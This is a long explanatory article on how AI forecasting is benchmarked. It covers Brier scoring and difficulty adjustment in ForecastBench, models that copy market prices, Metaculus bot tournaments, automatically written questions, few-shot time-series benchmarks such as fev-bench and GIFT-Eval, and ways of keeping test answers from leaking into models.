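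New systems wait 50 days because the Institute found that it needs about that much data to estimate their accuracy reliably. But by then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes a similar complaint about the whole leaderboard, where most resolved questions are short-range. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts made by people, but the timetable supports its point.

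### From a probability to a score

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The rule rewards honesty. Suppose that an event really has a 70% chance. These are the average scores for four possible forecasts:

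| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

Exaggerating to 90% is no better on average than saying 50%. The honest forecaster beats the one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, and does worse whenever the event doesn't happen. The average gap would reach two standard errors only after about 340 independent questions of this kind, so a forecasting benchmark needs many questions.

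Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the Brier score into an index that runs from 0 to 100:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and an average Brier score of 0.09 gives an index of 70. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that an index of 70 does not mean that 70% of answers were correct. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets an index of only 51.

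Kučinskas and colleagues claimed that the index rewards honesty as strictly as the Brier score does, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question with a 70% chance, an honest forecaster gets an average index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while one who says 100% gets 70. The leaderboard averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the advantage of exaggerating almost disappears with many questions. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to honesty.

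### When forecasters answer different questions

Systems enter ForecastBench at different times, so they answer different questions. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters (people who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments), who took part in July 2024. If one round has easier questions, every participant in it gets a better raw score.

The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, this is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. The following made-up forecasts are for two events that both happen:

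| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast | 70% | 90% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Adjusted score | −0.07 | +0.0075 |

The forecaster's raw score is much better on question B, but almost anybody would have done well there, and the forecaster did slightly worse than the market. On question A, the forecaster knew something that the market price didn't reflect. The adjusted score is therefore better on question A.

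For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's usual level and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the answers together. The method can compare forecasters who answered different questions only if a chain of systems with overlapping questions links them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters depends entirely on such intermediate systems.

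To turn an adjusted score back into an index, the leaderboard adds a constant, which for market questions is the average difficulty of the whole pool. This constant changes. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis by a pseudonymous author who published the code, worked through the effect on the superforecasters. Their adjusted market score is −0.0173. In August 2026 the constant was 0.0769, which gave them an index of

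100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

In April it had been 80.3. Nobody had changed a forecast, but the newer questions in the pool were harder for the market, so the constant rose by 37%. Scores on the same day are comparable, but a graph of index values published over several months could show a decline that never happened.

The case for adjusting scores is still good. Dominus reports that in the Institute's simulations, rankings from adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings from ordinary Brier scores. Simulated forecasters may behave more regularly than real ones, but the gap is large.

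### Copying the market price

Entrants also see the price of each market question on the freeze date. The price is a very good estimate of the outcome, so a system can get a respectable score by repeating it, even without knowing the outcome. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best language model on the leaderboard, nearly repeated the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and half of them were within 0.5 percentage points.

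Dominus calculated what pure copying would earn. Somebody who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly 0, and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, which adds 0.0076 to the average Brier score. A copier would therefore get

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

On the August leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries had a market score at or below this line.

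The analysis also covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For every entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much luck could have changed its average. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

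The count of 442 is somewhat harsh. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they received, but the test uses the adjusted score, which compares them with the newer price from the due date. An entry that exactly copied the price it received could therefore be among the 442. The entries also go back to 2024, so many presumably use models that no serious forecaster would choose today.

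Without the correction, the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) and Cassi, a system from the company CassiAI (p = 0.004), look better than the market. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This reason is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited before they answered any questions, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention by ranking high on the same leaderboard.

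The clearest evidence comes from the Institute's own models, which it runs on identical questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher. These models had only basic prompts and no access to news, so a system that can search would probably score above 51.5 without the price. Many of the prices also leave little room for improvement, since about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

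Dominus is cautious about explaining why a forecast is close to the price. The forecaster may have copied the price, looked up the current one, or reached the same number independently, and outside developers don't publish their prompts.

The Institute told Dominus that the price on the due date is the right reference for entrants on the main leaderboard because they have search tools. The Institute also states in its published method that forecasters should rank above the market only if they outperform it. These are good reasons to subtract the market's error, but the resulting index still doesn't measure unaided forecasting. Dominus asks only that the leaderboard show the copier's score as a line. The Institute also has a Baseline leaderboard for models that get no prices, but told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

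Measuring betting returns is another way to avoid rewarding systems for copying the market price. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from prediction markets and reports the return on simulated bets as well as accuracy. A forecast that matches the price gives no reason to bet, so it earns no return.

### Bots against professional forecasters

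Metaculus hides the human forecasts instead. Its benchmark, FutureEval, includes a leaderboard of models that are all given the same simple prompt. It also runs tournaments in which outside developers' forecasting bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament held from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

Metaculus opened the questions to the bots one at a time, day and night, and closed each after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their record on its site, answered 99 of the same questions in a private tournament, where they could discuss them with each other. They had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, so neither side had later news. Because the professionals' forecasts were hidden, the bots could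 not copy them, though a bot could still find a betting market on the same event.

To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten bots into one team forecast and those of the ten professionals into another, using the median on yes/no questions. It picked the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, because a team picked by results on the 99 shared questions would have included bots that were merely lucky on them.

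The head-to-head score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens. The score is 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) = −15. If the event doesn't happen, the score is calculated from the chances they gave of it not happening, 40% and 30%, and is +29.

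This logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. If the bots say 1%, the professionals say 10%, and the event happens, the bots lose 230 points, 15 times as much as in the first case, while the difference in Brier scores is only 2.4 times as large. Which rule is better depends on the use. The logarithmic rule suits somebody who insures against floods, for whom treating a 10% risk as 1% is a disaster.

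The bots averaged −1.25 in the spring, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03.

Unlike ForecastBench, FutureEval also includes questions with numerical answers, such as the average price of petrol in April. Bots must answer these with a full probability distribution, which some developers exploited. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, their bots put all the probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers. This raised their scores without improving the forecasts, and people entering forecasts by clicking on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that lists the possible values.

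### Having models write the questions

Questions like these take skilled writers a long time. Templates take less work, but many template questions are dull or closely related. A hundred questions about share prices on the same day give far less evidence of forecasting skill than a hundred independent ones.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web access to write forecasting questions. They began with 2,500 seeds, mostly recent news articles, plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500 share index. One agent read a seed, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and a second agent made each question precise. Without the searches, the models wrote questions about events that could no longer happen, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end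 of 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026.

This produced 14,073 questions. Other agents then judged whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was unambiguous and whether another agent could find the answer. A question had to get the top mark on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the original set.

Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro later looked up the outcomes, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand and found four errors. At the expert's pace of 13 minutes per question, doing all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

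Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions are too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their claim to have beaten human question writers is uncertain, because the estimate rests on three bad questions in a sample of 100 and its 95% interval extends to 8.4%. Other experts read 149 of the questions, rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

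Wrongly recorded outcomes also limit how good a score can get. Two of the four errors turned a yes into a no or the reverse. If that happens to 2% of questions, a forecaster who always gives 95% to the true outcome will average about 0.02 instead of 0.0025. This affects all systems, so it matters less for ranking them than for judging how close any of them is to a perfect score.

Stronger models did better on the finished set, as they should on a sound test. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. But Gemini 3 Pro came out after the October research stage. It worked from GPT-5's saved notes, with a false date in its prompt, so its result depends on its knowledge cut-off in the way that Karger and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also looked up most of the outcomes, so any misreading it repeated when forecasting would have counted in its favour.

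Metaculus already writes and resolves questions automatically in MiniBench, a smaller contest that starts every two weeks with about 60 questions. Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of its main tournament, but developers find out quickly whether a change to their bot helped.

### Distant, conditional and causal questions

All these methods favour events whose outcomes will soon be known. ForecastBench includes questions about dates ten years away, but developers will have replaced every model that answered them by then.

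Conditional questions are also awkward, because the condition may never be met. The canteen's manager might want to know how many meals the canteen would sell if it raised its prices. If the canteen then keeps its prices the same, nobody learns the answer. A market would have to return the traders' money, which is one reason few markets offer such questions.

Asking for joint probabilities partly avoids this problem. Half of the questions in ForecastBench's original 1,000-question rounds were pairs, and a system had to give a probability for each of the four ways a pair could turn out. If a system gives a 20% chance to a price rise, and a 5% chance to a price rise together with sales above 3,000 meals, its conditional forecast is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The 20% and 5% forecasts can both receive an ordinary Brier score whether or not the canteen raises its price. According to Astral Codex Ten,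 a blog whose author spoke to the Institute's staff, an earlier test by the Institute found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help the manager. Suppose the system gives a 75% chance of selling more than 3,000 meals if prices stay the same. The manager can't conclude that raising prices would reduce sales. The canteen may raise its prices only when the school is losing pupils, and then sales would have fallen anyway. The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares the same November with and without the price rise. Only one of those Novembers will happen, so no market or dataset can settle the question.

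The Institute's answer, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, is to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times from each version. If a player wins 60 of 100 games after signing a treaty and 45 of 100 without it, the treaty raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points, and a scorer can compare a forecast with that number.

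Replaying a game also removes much of the noise. If a forecast gives 60% to an event with a 70% chance, enough replays of that one game would reveal the ten-point error without hundreds of other questions.

The blog describes the method but gives no results. It defends using a game by arguing that, although the real world may be harder to forecast, performance could drop by about the same amount from ordinary to causal questions in both. This is a plausible starting assumption, but nobody has shown it to be true. In Freeciv, a fixed program produces every effect, so a model that knows the rules can work out much of what a treaty will do, but no one has such rules for an economy or even a school canteen.

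## Forecasting a number series from few examples

ForecastBench turns regularly updated data into yes/no questions. In series forecasting, forecasters predict the numbers themselves. For example, they might use six weekly totals to predict how many meals a school canteen will sell in each of the next four weeks.

Forecasters used to fit a separate model to each series or dataset. Newer models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, first train on a huge, mixed collection of series and can then forecast one they have never seen. They seem well suited to the canteen, which has too few figures to train a model on. The usual leaderboards are weak evidence of this, though, because most of their series are much longer than six values.

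### Three meanings of few-shot

The term "few-shot" comes from language models, where a shot is a solved example in the prompt. Das, Faw and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* that it has no clear definition for number series. It could describe at least three tasks:

| Task | What the model has to learn from | One shot |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | The first few values of the series | One past value |
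| Related series | A few other series of the same kind | One whole series |
| Event question | A few earlier questions with their outcomes | One solved question |

A school canteen that opened last week has almost no history, but its forecaster could use other schools' records. A model might forecast well from those records and still be poor at extending a series of six values with no other data, so a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

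"Zero-shot" is even easier to misread. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses it to mean forecasting a series that the model did not train on. The model may still receive a long history. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past values, and Das and colleagues call their model zero-shot even when its prompt contains 50 example series. A model with a high zero-shot score may therefore still forecast poorly from six values.

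Event questions have had the least attention. A designer could put 0, 5 or 20 solved questions in the prompt and compare the Brier scores, but neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval varies this number. Such a test would need a control, because if 16 of the 20 solved questions ended in "no", the model might only learn to give lower probabilities. The control could be another copy of the model that is told only that 80% of the solved questions ended in "no".

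### Building the test

Suppose a designer has three years of sales from 40 canteens, picks a date, hides everything after it, and asks the model to forecast the next four weeks. To test short histories, the designer gives the model the last 6 weeks of sales before the date, then repeats the test with 12, 24 and 52 weeks. To test the use of related series, the designer always gives the model 6 weeks from the target canteen, plus the records of 0, 1, 5 or 20 other canteens.

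The hidden weeks have to be the same in all the runs being compared, or an easier month could look like learning. The cutoff date also has to apply to the other canteens' records. If those ran through November, a sudden dip would reveal the school holiday. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates makes the result less dependent on one unusual month.

The designer then plots error against the number of examples. A falling curve shows that the model uses the examples. If the curve is flat, the model is probably relying on what it learnt in pretraining, even if its error is low.

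### Scaling the error

An error of 8 meals is small for a large school and big for a tiny one, so designers divide it by the error of a naive forecast. If the model is wrong by 8 meals a day on average and the naive forecast by 10, then

scaled error = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Anything below 1 beats the naive forecast. A skill score reports the same result as the improvement, which here is 20%.

A model's score depends heavily on the choice of naive forecast. Das and colleagues repeat the last value. Most current benchmarks use the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as last Friday's sales for this Friday. If this canteen sells far more on Fridays, repeating the last value might be wrong by 40 meals, and the same model would score 0.2.

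The most common version, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides by the naive forecast's average error over the known history. This works badly when the history is short. Monthly data usually has a 12-month cycle, so 14 months of history provide only two comparisons, and 12 months provide none. Dividing by the naive forecast's error on the hidden dates avoids the problem.

Many benchmarks also score a full predicted distribution. For each date, the model forecasts several quantiles, such as the number of meals that sales have a 90% chance of staying below. If this number is 360 and the canteen sells 380, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. If it sells 340, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. The loss per meal is nine times larger when the forecast is too low than when it is too high, so the expected loss is lowest at the number that sales have a 10% chance of exceeding. The losses are averaged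 over nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so a narrow range scores well if sales fall inside it and badly if they don't. As with the Brier score, a model can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its actual forecast.

### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) collects 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from finance, energy, health and other fields. It holds out the last 10% of each dataset. It tests 17 methods on 97 combinations of dataset, time interval and forecast length.

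Pretrained models did best on short forecasts, but PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, did best on long ones. Its average rank on long forecasts was 4.4, compared with 11.0 for the largest version of Chronos. Aksu and colleagues blame the step-by-step forecasting used by TimesFM and the first Chronos, which lets early errors accumulate. Chronos-2 predicts many steps at once, and its developers report that it now leads on this benchmark.

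*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks built from 96 datasets. In 46 of the tasks, the model also gets covariates, extra information such as planned promotions or the weather. The table shows skill scores against the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | How it learns | Single-number forecasts | Full distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% |
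| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| CatBoost | Trained on each task | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| TFT | Trained on each task | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | Fitted to each series | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the last cycle | 0% | 0% |

The seasonal naive forecast is a weak baseline, so the 35.5% reduction in error overstates what someone who already uses classical methods should expect from Chronos-2. Compared with the statistical ensemble, which combines classical methods, Chronos-2 reduces the error by 1 − 0.645 / 0.836 = 23%, which is still a large improvement.

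Many of the same people developed fev-bench and Chronos-2, so other evidence is useful. In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 pretrained models on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were again the top three. By September 2026, TimesFM-3 had overtaken Chronos-2 on fev-bench, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). That report's own model came sixth of 29, although its developers built it for ordinary tables and did not tune it on time series.

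These results don't cover the canteen. To forecast *H* future values, fev-bench requires at least 2*H* + 1 past ones, so a ten-week forecast needs 21 weeks of history. Six weeks of history would allow a forecast of at most two weeks.

### When the history is short

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) comes closer to the test that the canteen needs. It trains classical methods on between 2% and 100% of the training data from 30 datasets to find how much they need to overtake pretrained models that have had no further training. On six datasets, the classical methods overtook the pretrained models with 5% of the data or less. On eight others, they needed between 24 and 22,177 values.

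The study found one reliable rule, which is that the pretrained model was the right choice when data was scarce and the series had fewer than 700 training values and a noticeable seasonal pattern. Ten datasets fitted this description. With less than a fifth of the history, classical methods lost on four of them and didn't have enough data to run on the other six. The rule is useful in practice, but winning by default on those six isn't evidence that the pretrained model's forecasts were good. The pretrained models in the study, such as Chronos-Bolt, are older than Chronos-2, so newer ones may keep their lead over classical methods for longer.

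Further training on the target data rarely helped, and it made forecasts for short series up to 52% worse. This suggests that when only a few values are available, they are more useful as input to the model than as training data.

### Learning from related series

Das and colleagues trained a version of TimesFM to use other series from the same dataset as examples when it forecasts the target. They put a marker between the examples because, without one, several straight upward trends joined end to end would look like a single zigzag.

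On 18 public datasets, the new version had 7% less error than ordinary TimesFM and was about 3% better than a TimesFM retrained on each dataset. It made all its forecasts in 4 minutes, while a less compute-intensive form of retraining took 115 minutes. Retraining did better on some large datasets and worse on small ones such as yearly tourism, consistent with the finding about short series.

More examples might help only because they give the model more data. To test this, Das and colleagues trained another version of TimesFM that takes a longer history of the target series as input. It beat ordinary TimesFM by 1%, while four examples with the same total length gave a 3% improvement. This is good evidence that related series provide useful information that a longer history doesn't.

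In further tests on two sets of hourly readings from electricity transformers, accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 1 to 50. This is a proper few-shot curve, but each example can have 640 values, so 50 examples can contain up to 32,000. The results show that the model can learn from related series, but they give much less evidence of how well it would forecast from six weeks of data from each of five canteens.

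Chronos-2 can also share information between series. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), who introduced the model in *Chronos-2*, call this few-shot learning and expect it to help most when histories are short. In an extended version of the paper (2026), they report that turning on this sharing raised the model's fev-bench skill score by 4.1 percentage points. But the same setting also lets the model use covariates, so the gain may have little to do with learning from similar series.

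Their test on German consumer prices separates the two better. It covers 110 product groups, each with few past values because the data is monthly. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as classical methods when it forecast each group alone. When it forecast related groups together, such as different kinds of food, it beat the best classical method on most of them by small margins. Ansari and colleagues also report that sharing information between series helped especially on a set of 27 tasks with short histories. Both experiments compare sharing with no sharing, so neither shows how many related series a forecaster needs.

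### Series that need words

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) contains 71 tasks in which the model needs the accompanying text to make a good forecast. The designers started from 2,644 real series and sometimes altered the numbers to match the text. In one task, the text mentions that a cash machine will be out of use on certain days, which past withdrawals could not reveal, and the designers set the withdrawals on those days to zero.

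Text can also replace missing history. In another task, the few values given suggest a steady rise, but the text describes a peak every summer and gives the series' past average. Someone forecasting canteen sales from six weeks of data would similarly use the school calendar.

The scoring rule compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, gives extra weight to the dates the text is about, and penalises forecasts that break a stated limit. The best method was to give a language model the numbers and the text and ask for a forecast. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest average error (0.159, against 0.274 for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank, so it was probably good on most tasks and very wrong on a few. Both models date from 2024, so the benchmark's design is now more informative than its ranking.

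### Series that the models have seen before

Public series are limited in number, and developers use many of them for pretraining. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a published comparison on an electricity dataset that every tested model had been trained on. In another comparison, Chronos had 40% less error than the best conventional model on a dataset from its own training collection. In a third, on datasets without such overlap, the best pretrained model's advantage was only 0.3% to 14%. The comparisons use different data, so leakage of test data into training may not explain the whole difference, but it makes the largest claimed advantages doubtful.

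Aksu and colleagues found that GIFT-Eval partly overlaps with the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Salesforce's own Moirai. They published a separate training collection of about 230 billion values that doesn't overlap with GIFT-Eval, and retrained Moirai on it. This avoids the overlap only for developers who use that collection.

Developers have to declare any overlap between their model's training data and the test data in fev-bench. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's score on each affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no overlap. They replaced Moirai-2.0's scores on 28 tasks. The rule discourages developers from training on the test data, but it depends on their honesty. It also doesn't count the same data at a different time interval as overlap, so a model could train on hourly electricity use and then forecast the daily totals.

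Related series cause a subtler problem. If a model trains on one canteen's sales, its training data already reflects the holidays and heatwaves that affected neighbouring canteens on the same dates, even if it doesn't include their sales. Qiao and colleagues flag pairs of series that rise and fall almost together, and people then decide whether to remove one. They might drop a car park that fills up at the same times as another but keep two linked economic indicators. This makes the tasks less repetitive, but it can't show whether a similar series was in a model's training data.

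New datasets help avoid leakage for a while. *TS-ICL* (2026) could include models in its comparison on TIME that it excluded elsewhere because of leakage. But TIME is now public, and Shchur and colleagues note that future models could train on it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring a model only on dates after its knowledge cut-off and updating the data automatically. It also compares results before and after June 2024, the cut-off of two language models. The results of two time-series models whose training data ruled out leakage changed by less than 2%, so the later period was probably not much harder. A much larger drop in another model's performance would suggest that it had memorised the earlier data.

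### What the average leaves out

The short series in a benchmark may hardly affect its overall score. GIFT-Eval has 22,974 yearly series with about 37 values each. They make up 16% of its series but only one of its 97 configurations, so a model could do much worse on them and barely move in the ranking. TIME, the benchmark with the cleanest data, is even less useful for the canteen because it has no yearly data and its designers discarded series they considered too short.

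Qiao and colleagues found that model rankings changed when they averaged over individual series instead of tasks, but they did not decide which method is better. They also found that models often predict a nearly flat line for a volatile series and still get a good score. In one example, TimesFM-2.5 had a scaled error of 0.66 although its forecast missed the spikes entirely. They recommend looking at both the scores and plots of the forecasts.

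Breaking down results by length of history would help show how well models forecast short series. Aksu and colleagues already report results by field, time interval, forecast length and number of variables, and they have the data to add a breakdown for series with fewer than 50 past values. Even that would not test forecasting from only six past values, as in the canteen example.

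## Can the answers be kept from the models?

The developer of a time-series model can list its training datasets, as fev-bench requires. Large language models train on much of the public web, and their developers rarely publish the details, so a benchmark designer usually has to infer what a model's training data included.

Models can get a benchmark's answers in four ways. The most direct is training on the test items. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The bugs and their fixes were already public when designers turned them into a test, so they could easily end up in training data.

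A near copy in the training data can be almost as useful to a model as an exact copy. A homework site, for example, might have the canteen problem in other words and with other numbers. Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that match a test, but reworded items escape such searches, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) note in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Renaming the blocks in a planning problem is one way to check whether a model relies on a near copy. The answer to a forecasting question can appear in training text that doesn't resemble the question, such as an ordinary news report of the outcome.

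An agent can also find the answer by searching during the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated January but highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October.

The choice of question can also give the answer away. Suppose a designer in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A forecaster who knows that the designer already has the answer can infer that it is "no".

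### Hiding, marking and dating the test

Keeping a test set secret helps keep its questions out of training data, at least until someone sends them to a model on its developer's servers. Secrecy doesn't protect against near copies of the questions in the training data, or stop an agent from finding the answers if it can search a public website that has them.

Some benchmark designers publish their files but put a marker string, a long random code, in each one. Model developers can then remove every document with that code from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on a marked file. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and it misses documents, such as blog posts, that discuss a problem without copying the code.

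The official date of a model's training cutoff may be wrong, so writing the items after that date may not keep the answers from the model. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it replied that there was no record of a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. They acknowledge that the model could have guessed, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a stricter limit, although a developer can still add newer facts to the instructions that an app gives its model.

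Telling a model to ignore what it learnt after a certain date doesn't work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says this is because models can't reliably tell what date a piece of their knowledge comes from. It instead breaks a forecast's written reasoning into separate claims and traces each to a date. This can catch a forecast that cites a later event, but could miss one that relies on a later event without mentioning it.

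### Waiting for the future or replaying the past

Live questions close all four routes because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model answers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had models forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches before kick-off. But nobody can repeat the experiment with a newer model once the matches have been played, and the next World Cup is in 2030.

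Live tournaments have a serious drawback for developers. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, points out that developers cannot rerun last quarter's questions with the old prompt after a tournament ends, so a better score may only reflect easier questions.

FutureSearch therefore prefers a backtest, a test on past events in which the model gets only information that was available before they happened. The answers are already known, so scoring takes minutes, and the developer can change one part of the agent and test it again. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 twice on the same 1,367 questions and got an average Brier score of 0.130 both times. They say their full set of 1,417 questions can detect differences as small as 0.004.

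A backtest may also repeat the same mistake every time it is run. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered from the fact that they had been included. The first dataset included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, but some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can't resolve "no" before its deadline, so any in the dataset must have resolved "yes".

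Questions that a model writes from old news can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. In the dataset it came from, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

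They recommend using a question only if the designer could already have confirmed every possible answer. This would remove the question about Queen Elizabeth, but the Detroit question would be just as odd. Liptay and colleagues avoid both problems more simply, by using most of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote in October 2025, before anybody knew the outcomes.

### Sealing a copy of the web

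A forecaster also needs sources to read, and these can reveal later events. Search engines let users set a latest date, but a page may have changed since its stated date, or it may have a sidebar with today's headlines. The order of the results can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology. Even if all the pages really dated from before the limit, an agent could have inferred from their ranking that a virus laboratory was about to matter.

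*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, 2025) replaced live search with stored web pages. For each of 299 questions, FutureSearch saved tens of thousands of pages when it created the question. Agents could read only those pages, which can't contain news from after they were saved. Bench to the Future 2 (Liptay and colleagues) has about 10,100 pages per question, or 16.2 million in total, of which 8.7 million are distinct.

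*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) identifies a weakness in this design. The search tool takes its ranking from today's Google and then drops any page that isn't in the stored copy. Pages that became prominent because of later events can therefore still rank near the top, as the tool's developers acknowledge. This can leak information about those events even though the set of pages is fixed, but it is unclear how much it helps an agent. The same query can also return different results in different runs.

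*FutureSim* (2026) instead replays the news in order. Its 330 questions resolved between January and March 2026, and agents can open only articles published up to the current simulated day. They can browse the raw files in folders sorted by date, without any ranking.

A stored copy may also lack the page that a good forecaster would have found. Liptay and colleagues ran their best agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues say they can't tell whether the decisive page was missing, the agent reasoned badly, or the outcome was a real surprise.

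Blocking access to the live web doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so these benchmarks expire as newer models train on later data. Most frontier models now have training cutoffs later than the questions in the first Bench to the Future. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the second set, only months after those questions resolved. The third set is already in use. FutureSearch's results page lists 2,386 questions for it, while Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,907, with fewer yes/no questions but more numerical ones. The set has evidently changed, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

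### Screening live pages

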